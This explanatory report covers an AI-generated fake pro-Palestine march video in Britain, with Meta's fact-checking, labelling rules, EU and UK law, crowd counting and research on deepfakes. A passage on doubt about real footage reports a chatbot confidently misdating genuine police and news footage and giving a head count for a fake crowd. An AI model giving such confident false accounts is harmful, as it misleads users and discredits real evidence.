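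Fact-checkers can also rate an AI-generated picture of a crowd "false". Full Fact gave that rating to a picture shared as the Unite the Kingdom march of May 2026, because it had been online before the march. The picture had a SynthID watermark, so "altered" might have fitted too, but the date was probably easier to prove.

### What a rating does to a post

A rating doesn't remove the post. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* says the company may show a post to fewer people if it is rated false, altered or partly false, and may do the same with copies its software finds nearly identical. A single check of a reel like this one can therefore cover reposts that no fact checker has seen.

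People who still come across the post see a label with its rating and information from the fact checker. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, anyone who tries to share it also gets a pop-up with the fact checker's article, and people who had already shared it get a notification. So some viewers of the march reel may have learned that it was fake only after sharing it.

The effect on earnings is less clear, because Meta's rule barring content rated "false" from earning money doesn't mention "altered". Read literally, the rule might allow a reel with one "altered" rating to keep earning, though a cut in its audience would reduce the income. Accounts that repeatedly share content with either rating can lose the ability to earn or advertise, and Meta may also stop recommending them.

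Meta has enforced these penalties poorly against some of the worst offenders. The Social Science Research Council's *New Report* summarises a study of 290 Facebook pages, each fact-checked at least ten times by one of Meta's partners between 2020 and 2025. Some pages collected as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments. Meta invited others to join its payment scheme, including one with 464 fact checks. The study covered only repeat offenders, so the results don't show what happens to an ordinary account after one rating. But they suggest that an occasional rating might not deter a page that posts fake marches for money.

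The location of the account behind the march reel is unknown, but it may matter too. Meta no longer gives American accounts a strike for sharing fact-checked content, and it discourages fact checkers elsewhere from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country.

### Community Notes in the United States

In the United States, Meta has replaced fact checkers with Community Notes. Users write notes to add context to posts, and Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

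BusinessCloud quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the change was about "getting back to our roots around free expression". Zuckerberg also accused fact checkers of political bias. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, rejects that charge in the charity's *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* and says it checks claims from all sides equally rigorously. In *Meta fact-checking partner calls end of scheme ‘a backwards step’*, Maher (2025) reports that Morris also called the decision "a backwards step". Full Fact had a financial interest in the programme, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

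One can argue for notes without claiming that fact checkers are biased. A small group of professionals can review only a small share of posts, and some users will never trust organisations that Meta selects and pays. A note approved by people on both sides may persuade those users more easily. Meta says it now adds notes to twice as many American posts a day as it labelled under the old programme.

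The published figures are hard to compare. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the 50,000 notes that Meta reported after a year and a half in the US with 49.3 million pieces of content with fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. Mündges coordinates the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, one of the two bodies that certify Meta's fact-checking partners, and his comparison favours fact-checkers. The European total includes every copy that Meta's software matched to a fact check, so one article can account for thousands of labels. This matching is also an advantage of fact-check labels, since each copy of a post needs its own note under Community Notes.

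*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) tests more directly whether the notes reach posts that professionals have found to be false. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025 had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X, which has run Community Notes for longer. Meta replied that its programme needed time to establish itself. The test covers one fact checker and doesn't include Facebook, but 3% is very low for a system meant to replace fact-checking.

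Notes also don't reduce a post's reach. If the march reel had spread only in the US, a volunteer would have had to write a note on it, and people who disagree about Gaza would have had to approve it. They might well have agreed that the crowd was fake, because that isn't a question about the war, but the reel would have kept its full reach both before and after they approved the note.

The British programme may not last. Full Fact called its long-term future uncertain in April 2025. On 9 September 2026, less than three weeks before the march verdict, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta hopes notes will make the fact-checking programme there unnecessary but has given no date. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation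 decisions, objected that notes often rely on the work of fact checkers. If so, removing the fact checkers would make the notes worse.

### When Facebook adds an AI label

Facebook adds its own "AI info" label when it detects certain signals from an AI tool or when the person posting says they used AI, whether or not the post is misleading. Meta's rules require people to disclose realistic video or sound that they have created or altered digitally, but someone passing off a fake march as real has little reason to comply.

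Automatic detection therefore matters more. When Meta announced its labelling plans in February 2024, it said it would look for two kinds of metadata: Content Credentials and a standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry body. It didn't mention SynthID, Google's watermark. It also said it couldn't yet detect such signals in video and audio from other companies' AI tools, so it would ask users to disclose that content. A reposted reel may still have the watermark but no metadata for Facebook to read.

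Tests in 2025 found that platforms failed to label many AI-generated files, even fresh ones. The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials, to eight platforms, including Facebook. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description. In a larger audit, reporters at Indicator, the publication that Mantzarlis co-founded, posted more than 500 pieces of AI content on several platforms, including Meta's Instagram, and found correct labels on only about 30%. Platforms may have improved since then.

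The march reel probably had no AI label when Full Fact rated it. Under Meta's rules, fact checkers can't rate media "altered" if it already has one of Meta's AI labels or another clear notice that AI was used. An invisible watermark presumably doesn't count as a clear notice, because Full Fact rated the Manchester video "altered" after finding a SynthID watermark in it.

If Facebook had put a small "AI info" label on the march reel, this rule could have protected the reel from an "altered" rating, which carries a stronger warning and reduces a post's reach. Full Fact could still have rated a separate false claim in the post, but the caption barely makes one.

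### An Oversight Board ruling on a fake protest

The closest Oversight Board case is from the Philippines. In March 2025, after the arrest of the former president Rodrigo Duterte, a Facebook user shared a video of a protest in Serbia. Added text and sound, including chants of Duterte's name, made it look like a protest in the Netherlands in support of him.

A user reported the video and Meta left it up. Meta's systems had queued it for fact checkers, but none reviewed it. In November 2025, the Board agreed that the video should stay on Facebook but ruled that Meta should have added a "high-risk" label. Meta reserves this more prominent label for digitally created or altered media that is especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter.

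The ruling shows that a fake protest video can need a prominent label even if no politician is shown saying something false. The case for labeling the British reel is stronger in one way, because its entire scene appears to be AI-generated, while the Philippine video used footage of a real Serbian crowd. But the Philippine video misrepresented the response to a particular arrest at a tense moment, and the British caption doesn't mention any event, so Meta could reasonably argue that the reel posed less risk. The Board's reasoning supports a visible label on the reel but doesn't clearly require the high-risk label.

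### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the UK in making disclosure a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act sets separate rules for "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", the people or organisations that use them.

Providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic pictures, video, sound and text so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The requirement doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

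Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, sound and video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Authorised police work is again exempt. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure can take a form that doesn't spoil the work.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A later amendment gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, but it didn't delay deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes.

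If a Google model made the march reel, Google had probably already done what the Act requires of providers, because software could detect the watermark. The Act doesn't require providers to add a label that people can see.

It is less clear whether the maker had to disclose that the video was fake. The Act doesn't count someone as a deployer if they use AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so a supporter who made the video for friends would be exempt. Someone running a page that earns money from its videos would find it hard to claim that exemption. Because no city is named, it is also debatable whether the reel resembles an existing place or event. The Act applies to people outside the EU only if the output of their AI system is used in the EU.

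If a commercial page in Dublin had made the same reel for Irish viewers in September 2026, Article 50 would probably have required a visible disclosure. It probably wouldn't have required one from a page in Britain or Vietnam aiming at British viewers. Someone who only reposted the finished video would not be a deployer, because they hadn't used the AI system.

Article 50 doesn't require Facebook to add the missing disclosure either. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may have to take to reduce risks to society. That leaves the platform more discretion than a duty to label every fake would.

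### What UK law requires

UK law has no general duty to label AI-generated video. The offence that seems closest to the march reel is false communications, in section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023. It applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and a prosecutor must prove that:

1. the person sent a message containing information they knew to be false;
2. they intended it to cause psychological or physical harm, beyond the trivial, to people likely to see it;
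3. they had no reasonable excuse for sending it.

Whoever made the reel knew that no camera had recorded the march, but someone who shared it in good faith did not. The main obstacle is the second element, an intention to harm the audience. Footage of a peaceful crowd might annoy some viewers and encourage others, but the offence covers neither effect. Wanting attention or advertising money doesn't count as intending harm. The reel would not meet the test unless messages or other posts showed that intention.

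Even a deepfake of a named politician can fall outside the false communications offence. Full Fact's 2026 annual report describes a deepfake from late 2025 in which the Conservative MP George Freeman appeared to announce that he was joining Reform UK. The video didn't meet the test for false communications. Police also couldn't use the electoral offence of making false statements about a candidate, because the video appeared outside the regulated period before an election. The march reel doesn't show a candidate, so the electoral offence wouldn't apply to it at any time.

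The Online Safety Act also places duties on platforms, but these mainly concern illegal content and harm to children. They cover misinformation only when it overlaps with something else the Act covers, such as stirring up racial hatred. Ofcom, the regulator, told platforms before the May 2026 elections that the Act doesn't specifically identify misinformation as a harm they must address. Facebook therefore had no clear duty under the Act to remove or label the reel.

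Electoral law wouldn't have helped either, because parties and campaigners don't have to label AI-generated material, even during an election. The National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference an offence, but prosecutors must link the conduct to a foreign power. A man running a page from abroad for advertising money doesn't meet that condition just because he is foreign.

### Full Fact's proposals

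Full Fact wants Parliament to require large platforms, search engines and widely used AI systems to show where AI-generated content came from. In its report, it calls for labels and metadata that stay with content as people share it between services, and names SynthID and Content Credentials as standards to build on. It also says independent detection tools should be able to read the signals, and researchers and fact checkers should have access to them.

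This proposal would have made the most difference to the march reel. The watermark was already in the file, so a law requiring Facebook to check for SynthID and show the result could have put a visible label on the post before Full Fact saw it. The UK wouldn't have needed to find the maker or prove a motive.

A law requiring an "AI-generated" label on every video in which SynthID is detected would mislabel real footage edited with AI. "Made or edited with AI" would be more accurate but less informative. People would also need a way to challenge false detections, and the law would do little about videos from tools that add no watermark.

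The charity's other proposals are less direct. It wants platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their systems pose to public debate, elections and public security. Such a duty might lead Facebook to limit payments for videos of fake political crowds, but it wouldn't guarantee a label on any particular post. Full Fact also wants the Representation of the People Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026, to require transparency about political deepfakes. That requirement could cover the reel if the bill followed the EU's definition, which includes places and events, but not if it covered only deepfakes of politicians and candidates.

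As introduced, the bill had no measures on AI-generated political content. Members of the committee examining it proposed several amendments on online platforms, but the committee rejected them as outside the bill's scope. The government said in March 2026 that it was considering whether to update electoral offences to cover deepfakes explicitly. In Full Fact's YouGov poll that month, 66% of UK adults said the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation. The poll had no questions about whether they would support a labelling law or how they would want a real video edited with AI to be labelled.

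## What harm a fake crowd does

People use pictures of crowds as evidence of how many others support a cause. A packed street seems to prove that Britain stands with Palestine, which a statement alone can't do. An AI-generated crowd isn't evidence of that support, though the support may still be real. So how badly the September reel misled viewers depends partly on how many people really march.

### Real marches and disputed totals

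According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met announces conditions for Palestine Coalition protest*, the groups that make up the Palestine Coalition have organised 35 large protests since October 2023.

A real demonstration also took place three days before Full Fact's verdict. In *فلسطين حاضرة بقوة بواجهة مؤتمر "حزب العمال" البريطاني وسط ضغوطات على الحكومة* (2026), the Palestinian news agency Safa describes a mass protest for Palestine in Liverpool on Saturday 26 September, as the Labour Party gathered there for its annual conference. Williamson (2026), in *Hundreds Defy Palestine Action Ban at Burnham’s First Labour Conference*, reports almost 200 people at a separate protest in the city the next day, against the ban on the group Palestine Action. A viewer who concluded from the reel that people had recently marched for Palestine in the UK was therefore right, but was misled about the scene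 and about any crowd size they inferred from it.

The best recent comparison is with 16 May 2026, when Tommy Robinson's Unite the Kingdom march and a rival march marking the Nakba, the displacement of Palestinians in 1948, both crossed central London. The Spectator reports that the Nakba march's organisers put its turnout at 250,000 and called it "ten times bigger" than Unite the Kingdom. Police told Full Fact that they estimated 15,000 to 20,000 people at the Nakba march and about 60,000 at Unite the Kingdom, so Unite the Kingdom was probably three to four times as large.

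The table compares police figures with higher figures from organisers, supporters or headlines. The figures for 2003 and September 2025 come from Full Fact's *Did police estimate three million people attended the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ march?*, and those for 2023 come from a freedom of information reply by the Metropolitan Police. The higher figure for October 2026 comes from Middle East Monitor's *An estimated quarter of a million join London march* (2026).

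| Date | March | Police figure | Higher figure | Higher figure divided by police figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Against the Iraq war | About 750,000 | 1 to 2 million | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 11 November 2023 | Pro-Palestine | About 300,000 | About 800,000 | 2.7 |
| 13 September 2025 | Unite the Kingdom | 110,000 to 150,000 | 3 million | 20 to 27 |
| 16 May 2026 | Unite the Kingdom | About 60,000 | Over 2 million | More than 33 |
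| 16 May 2026 | Pro-Palestine (Nakba) | 15,000 to 20,000 | 250,000 | 13 to 17 |
| 10 October 2026 | Pro-Palestine | 7,000 to 10,000 (forecast) | 250,000 | 25 to 36 |

The October police figure is only a forecast, and police forecasts can be badly wrong. The Unite the Kingdom rally of September 2025 drew three times as many people as the police had expected, according to The Spectator. Even if the October turnout was also three times the forecast, it would have been 30,000 at most. Prinsley (2026), in *Twenty arrested and Battle of Britain memorial vandalised at anti-Israel march*, described the October turnout only as "thousands".

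Organisers don't need AI to exaggerate, but a fake picture can look like proof of the exaggerated number. Malashenko (2026), in *Image Of Crowds Does NOT Show 'Unite The Kingdom' Rally In London*, examined an X post from 16 May that used an AI picture of a vast crowd. The picture had been online since February. The user gave the police figure as 50,000 and cited an estimate by Grok that the picture alone showed 200,000 to 400,000 people. None of those people existed, but the user treated the estimate as evidence that the police were wrong.

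### How to count a march

The simplest method multiplies the area a crowd covers by its density:

$$N = w \times l \times d$$

Here $w$ is the width of the street, $l$ is the length that the crowd fills, and $d$ is the number of people per square metre. A street 15 metres wide has 15,000 square metres per kilometre, so each kilometre holds 15,000 people at one person per square metre, 30,000 at two, and 60,000 at four, which is a tight crush. Two honest observers' estimates for the same street can differ by a factor of two or more because they judge the density differently.

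Milad Haghani, a crowd researcher at the University of Melbourne, told Full Fact that a million people would fill 40 Westminster Bridges end to end, "fully jam packed". That is 25,000 people per bridge, or nearly four per square metre, as the bridge is about 250 metres long and 26 metres wide. A crowd of "over two million" would need more than 80 bridges.

The Metropolitan Police use a version of this method. In the 2023 reply, the force said that commanders on the ground, CCTV operators and the helicopter crew report how much space a crowd takes up, how many people that space can hold and how dense the crowd is. Officers then apply "professional judgement" to reach a total. The force called the result an approximation to help its commanders. By 2026 the force was also using drones.

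A moving march is harder to count because people join late, leave early and spread out. A single photograph misses people who have gone home or are still waiting to set off. After a march against the far right in March 2026, the police put attendance at about 50,000 but said the crowd was so spread out that it was hard to judge, according to Newswav's *Tens of thousands march in London for biggest anti-far-right demonstration*. The organisers said they had outnumbered the September 2025 rally.

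A better method for a moving crowd is to stand at one point and measure how long the march takes to pass:

$$N = w \times d \times v \times t$$

Here $v$ is walking speed and $t$ is time. If marchers fill a 15-metre street at two per square metre and walk at 0.8 metres per second, 24 of them pass every second. A crowd of 20,000 would then pass in about 14 minutes, and 250,000 would take almost three hours. Real marches have gaps and thin patches, so both times would be longer, but someone with a watch could still easily tell the two claims about the Nakba march apart.

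This also helps to sort the disputes in the table. A gap of two or three times, as in 2003 and 2023, could come from honest disagreement about density and people who left early. A gap of 13 times or more is very hard to explain that way. If police counted 20,000 people at two per square metre, fitting 250,000 into the same area would take 25 per square metre, which is physically impossible. For the larger figure to be right, the police would have to have missed most of the march.

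None of these methods works on the September reel, because the street has no real width and the march never passed any point. In real footage, the view from a tall building would help with counting, since it shows gaps that a camera at street level hides. A viewer of the reel can come away thinking the march was huge, but has no way to check.

### Whether a bigger crowd changes minds

The strongest evidence that apparent turnout matters comes from an experiment on elected politicians in Belgium. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed them television news items about a demonstration, varying how many people marched, how much the marchers agreed with one another, how respectably they behaved and how committed they seemed. The politicians then said how important they found the issue, what position they took and what they intended to do. All three answers changed with the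 version they saw, and the size and unity of the crowd had the most influence.

The experiment is similar to a fake march because the politicians were reacting to a turnout that researchers had chosen. It also found no sign that the effect was limited to politicians who already sympathized with the protesters. However, the crowd appeared in what looked like a professional news report, which gave a number for the turnout. The reel didn't look like a professional news report and gave no number, and a British MP who wondered about a march could look up the police estimate. The politicians also answered straight after watching, so the study can't show whether the effect would have lasted until a vote.

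Research on real turnout shows larger effects, but they are less relevant to a fake. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied the American Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places more or less at random, which allowed a comparison of similar areas with large and small rallies. Places with good weather later had stronger local movements and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and each extra protester was associated with well over one extra vote. Their members of Congress also voted more conservatively.

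Much of that effect probably came from people who attended, met one another and went home to organise. An AI-generated crowd has no one who can do that organising. If outsiders' impressions of the crowd were the main cause, a convincing fake could have a similar effect, but the weather can't be used to tell which cause mattered more.

A fake could even reduce turnout. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected. The day before the march, the researchers gave some of them accurate information about other students' plans. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) reports that students became less likely to go when they learned that more people were going than they had thought. They may have felt that the march no longer needed them, or that it would make its point without them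 taking the risk.

London marchers face less danger than marchers in Hong Kong did, and many go partly for the company, so expecting a large crowd might make them more likely to attend. Still, the Hong Kong result is a good reason to doubt the common assumption that making a movement look bigger must help it. If a campaigner made the September video to encourage supporters, it could have led a few of them to stay at home.

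These studies make it plausible that a false impression of turnout can influence people, especially politicians who get it from a source they trust. But they give little reason to expect that one Facebook reel with no turnout figure, place or date would have much effect.

### Whether AI video changes beliefs

Believing that a march happened is different from changing one's mind about Gaza. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured belief and persuasion separately in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. Using 72 political clips, they showed 7,609 Americans either a clip, its transcript or nothing. People were more likely to believe that an event had taken place if they saw it on video than if they read the transcript. Video's advantage over text in changing their attitudes and intentions was much smaller.

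The clips weren't AI-generated, but a viewer who doesn't spot a fake is in much the same position. If the result applies to the reel, many people could have believed the march happened while very few became more or less sympathetic to the Palestinians. The gap between belief and persuasion is probably wider for a crowd than for a speech, because a silent street scene contains no argument.

AI video doesn't seem to be more deceptive than other false reports either. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, tested made-up scandals about politicians on Americans. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but text and audio versions of the same scandals convinced people about as often. A post claiming "half a million marched today" might therefore have misled people as much as the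 reel did. AI models have improved greatly since the researchers made their videos, so the result could be different now.

Labelling a video as fake may not stop it from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other bad behaviour, some after reading a warning that the video was fake, and then answered questions about whether the person was guilty. Most of those who were warned still relied on the video, including people who said they believed the warning.

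The result gives reason to doubt that an "AI info" label will solve the problem. But the researchers accept they can't rule out that participants, asked about guilt after watching a confession, may have assumed they were supposed to take the video into account. The participants also knew almost nothing else about the person. Most British adults have seen coverage of real Gaza marches for three years, so a fake one should have less influence on what they believe.

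The wording of a label also changes how much effect it has. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether or not it was true. A "false" label had about three times as much effect. The test used text, so the ratio may not hold for video. The results still suggest that a fact-check rating on the reel would reduce belief and sharing more than Facebook's own AI label, and that wrongly labelling a photograph of a real march as AI-generated would make people somewhat less likely to believe or share it.

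Some viewers will distrust any label. *Misinformation in the Age of AI* (2026), based on Focaldata's June 2026 survey of 2,326 people in Britain, reports that many respondents saw misinformation labels as a way for institutions to shore up their own power. The people who shared the November video of Union Jacks, in which a man says the media is hiding the march, may well share this view. To a viewer who does, a fact checker's warning could look like part of the cover-up.

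### Doubt about real footage

Fakes can also make people doubt genuine recordings. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, and it grows if the public knows convincing fakes are common. A government embarrassed by a large march could claim the crowd was AI-generated, and some people would believe it.

In the best-documented British case of people rejecting real protest footage, a chatbot misidentified a police video. On 13 September 2025, the Metropolitan Police posted a video on X of officers with riot shields clashing at a barrier with Unite the Kingdom protesters, who were trying to enter an area on Whitehall that police were using to keep two protests apart. When a user asked Grok where and when the footage was from, the chatbot replied that it appeared to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. Other users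 repeated the claim, some to large audiences.

Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) locates the video by matching a statue in it to that of the 8th Duke of Devonshire, which stands where Whitehall meets Horse Guards Avenue, about five minutes' walk from Trafalgar Square. YouTube videos from the day after the rally show the same spot. The police told a user that they had filmed the scene shortly before 3pm the previous day, and posted a labelled comparison of the location. Grok had misdated the video, but it gave the right date in many other replies, and a later reply acknowledged the mistake.

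By then the false claim had reached about two million views, according to Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. Newswav reports that Grok called the video fake. Full Fact's more precise account is that Grok treated the footage as real but gave it the wrong date and place. The false claim was therefore that the video had been miscaptioned. People could believe that without having seen an AI-generated crowd, so the case is weak evidence that AI fakes caused the doubt. It is much better evidence that a chatbot's confident answer can discredit real footage faster than the police can defend it.

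Something very similar happened in the United States a month later, in October 2025, when the broadcaster MSNBC showed an aerial shot of a "No Kings" crowd and Grok told users for days that the footage was from 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI* found that Grok was relying on a proposed Community Note that had passed no checks and offered no evidence. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, and he later deleted his post. This mistake did help one side, because it let opponents of the protest dismiss the footage of a large crowd as old.

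People have also suspected real footage of being AI-generated. When someone shared a clip of marchers with Union flags as the May 2026 rally, some commenters mentioned AI. Full Fact found that the footage was real but showed the September 2025 rally, so the post was still misleading.

Experiments support the liar's dividend for written reports, but much less for video. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then read a response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. When participants had read about the scandal, the false denial won back some support and worked better than apologising or staying silent, but it mostly failed when they had seen the scandal on video.

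That is reassuring for real footage of a march, but the researchers gathered their data before anyone could generate a lifelike street scene from a text prompt, when viewers had more reason to trust video. The finding may also apply less to marches because a distant crowd is harder to recognise than a politician.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. One version revealed at the end that the video was fake. Of the people who saw the other two, more were unsure whether the video was real than were deceived by it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less generally. A viewer who half suspects the September reel is fake might also become a little more sceptical of footage of the next genuine march.

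Less trust in social media isn't always harmful, since much of what people see there is false, but it is harmful when the doubt is selective. Barari and colleagues also asked people to tell deepfakes from real political videos, and found that party loyalty had a large effect on how they judged the real videos but not the fakes. People were more willing to call a real video fake if it hurt their own side. If the same is true of marches, people who dislike a cause would mostly use the existence of AI video to dismiss its real crowds. A run of fake pro-Palestine marches could therefore hurt the real movement more than looking larger helps it.

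### How many AI fakes cause harm

On 5 October 2026, six days after the verdict on the march video, Full Fact's training manager, Joseph O'Leary, wrote a comment piece about the AI fakes that make up nearly a quarter of the charity's checks. He asked how many of these fakes cause harm.

Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* reports that Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The charity chooses what to check, so these numbers don't measure how much of what the public sees is AI-generated. In its 2026 report, Full Fact said that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication.

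The charity has put figures on the harm in a study with the University of Westminster. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, researchers took 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026, tens of millions of times in total. They assessed each item with a model of how false information leads to harm. The results were:

- 94 items (83.9%) gave a substantially false or misleading picture, while the other 18 were wrong only in a narrow sense.
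- 46 items (41.1%) had a substantial potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm.
- 66 items (58.9%) had little or no such potential.

So most of the fakes were misleading, but most were probably harmless. If the 41.1% applied to all the AI content that Full Fact checks, potentially harmful AI fakes would make up about a tenth of its work. The researchers describe the sample as a snapshot of examples, and it wasn't designed to support that calculation. The model also estimates what an item could do, which doesn't prove that the item did harm. An item can be rated potentially harmful because it adds to the effect of many similar claims, even if it would do nothing alone.

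The study lists eight kinds of harm, including unrest or vigilante violence, financial loss, damage to health, and changes in social and political attitudes. Only the last of these fits the September reel well, because the reel contains no request for money, accusation or crime. Any effect on attitudes would probably come from repeated exposure to such videos. This kind of harm is the easiest to claim but also the hardest to measure.

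Videos like this may persuade only people who already agree with them. Someone who reposts a video of a huge march for Palestine with a flag in the caption usually supported Palestine beforehand, and the people who see the repost are often friends with similar views. A blog post from the LSE (2025) makes the related argument that visual misinformation gets its power from the political stories it fits, so fact-checking single items can't solve the problem.

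The experiments don't fully support the stronger version of the claim. In Wittenberg and colleagues' study, video had much the same effects across different groups of respondents, and the Belgian politicians responded to a large crowd whatever their starting position. The experiments measured these effects on attitudes in people who had to watch. Outside an experiment, Facebook's feed and people's own choices determine who sees a video, and that probably does more than stubbornness to limit how many minds it changes.

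A video can also do harm without converting anyone. A supporter of a cause may come away convinced that millions agree and that the police and the press are hiding it, as the X user with Grok's head count seemed to be. A vast invented crowd, such as the fake march for halal food, can make the threat feel larger to a viewer who already fears Muslims. The September reel could have had both effects on different viewers.

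Both effects are likely to be small for a single peaceful march with no date or place. Fakes that give viewers somebody to blame are more dangerous. The false video of pro-Palestine activists smashing up the Albion Arms linked a recognisable group to a crime at a named pub, so an angry viewer would have known where to go and whom to look for.
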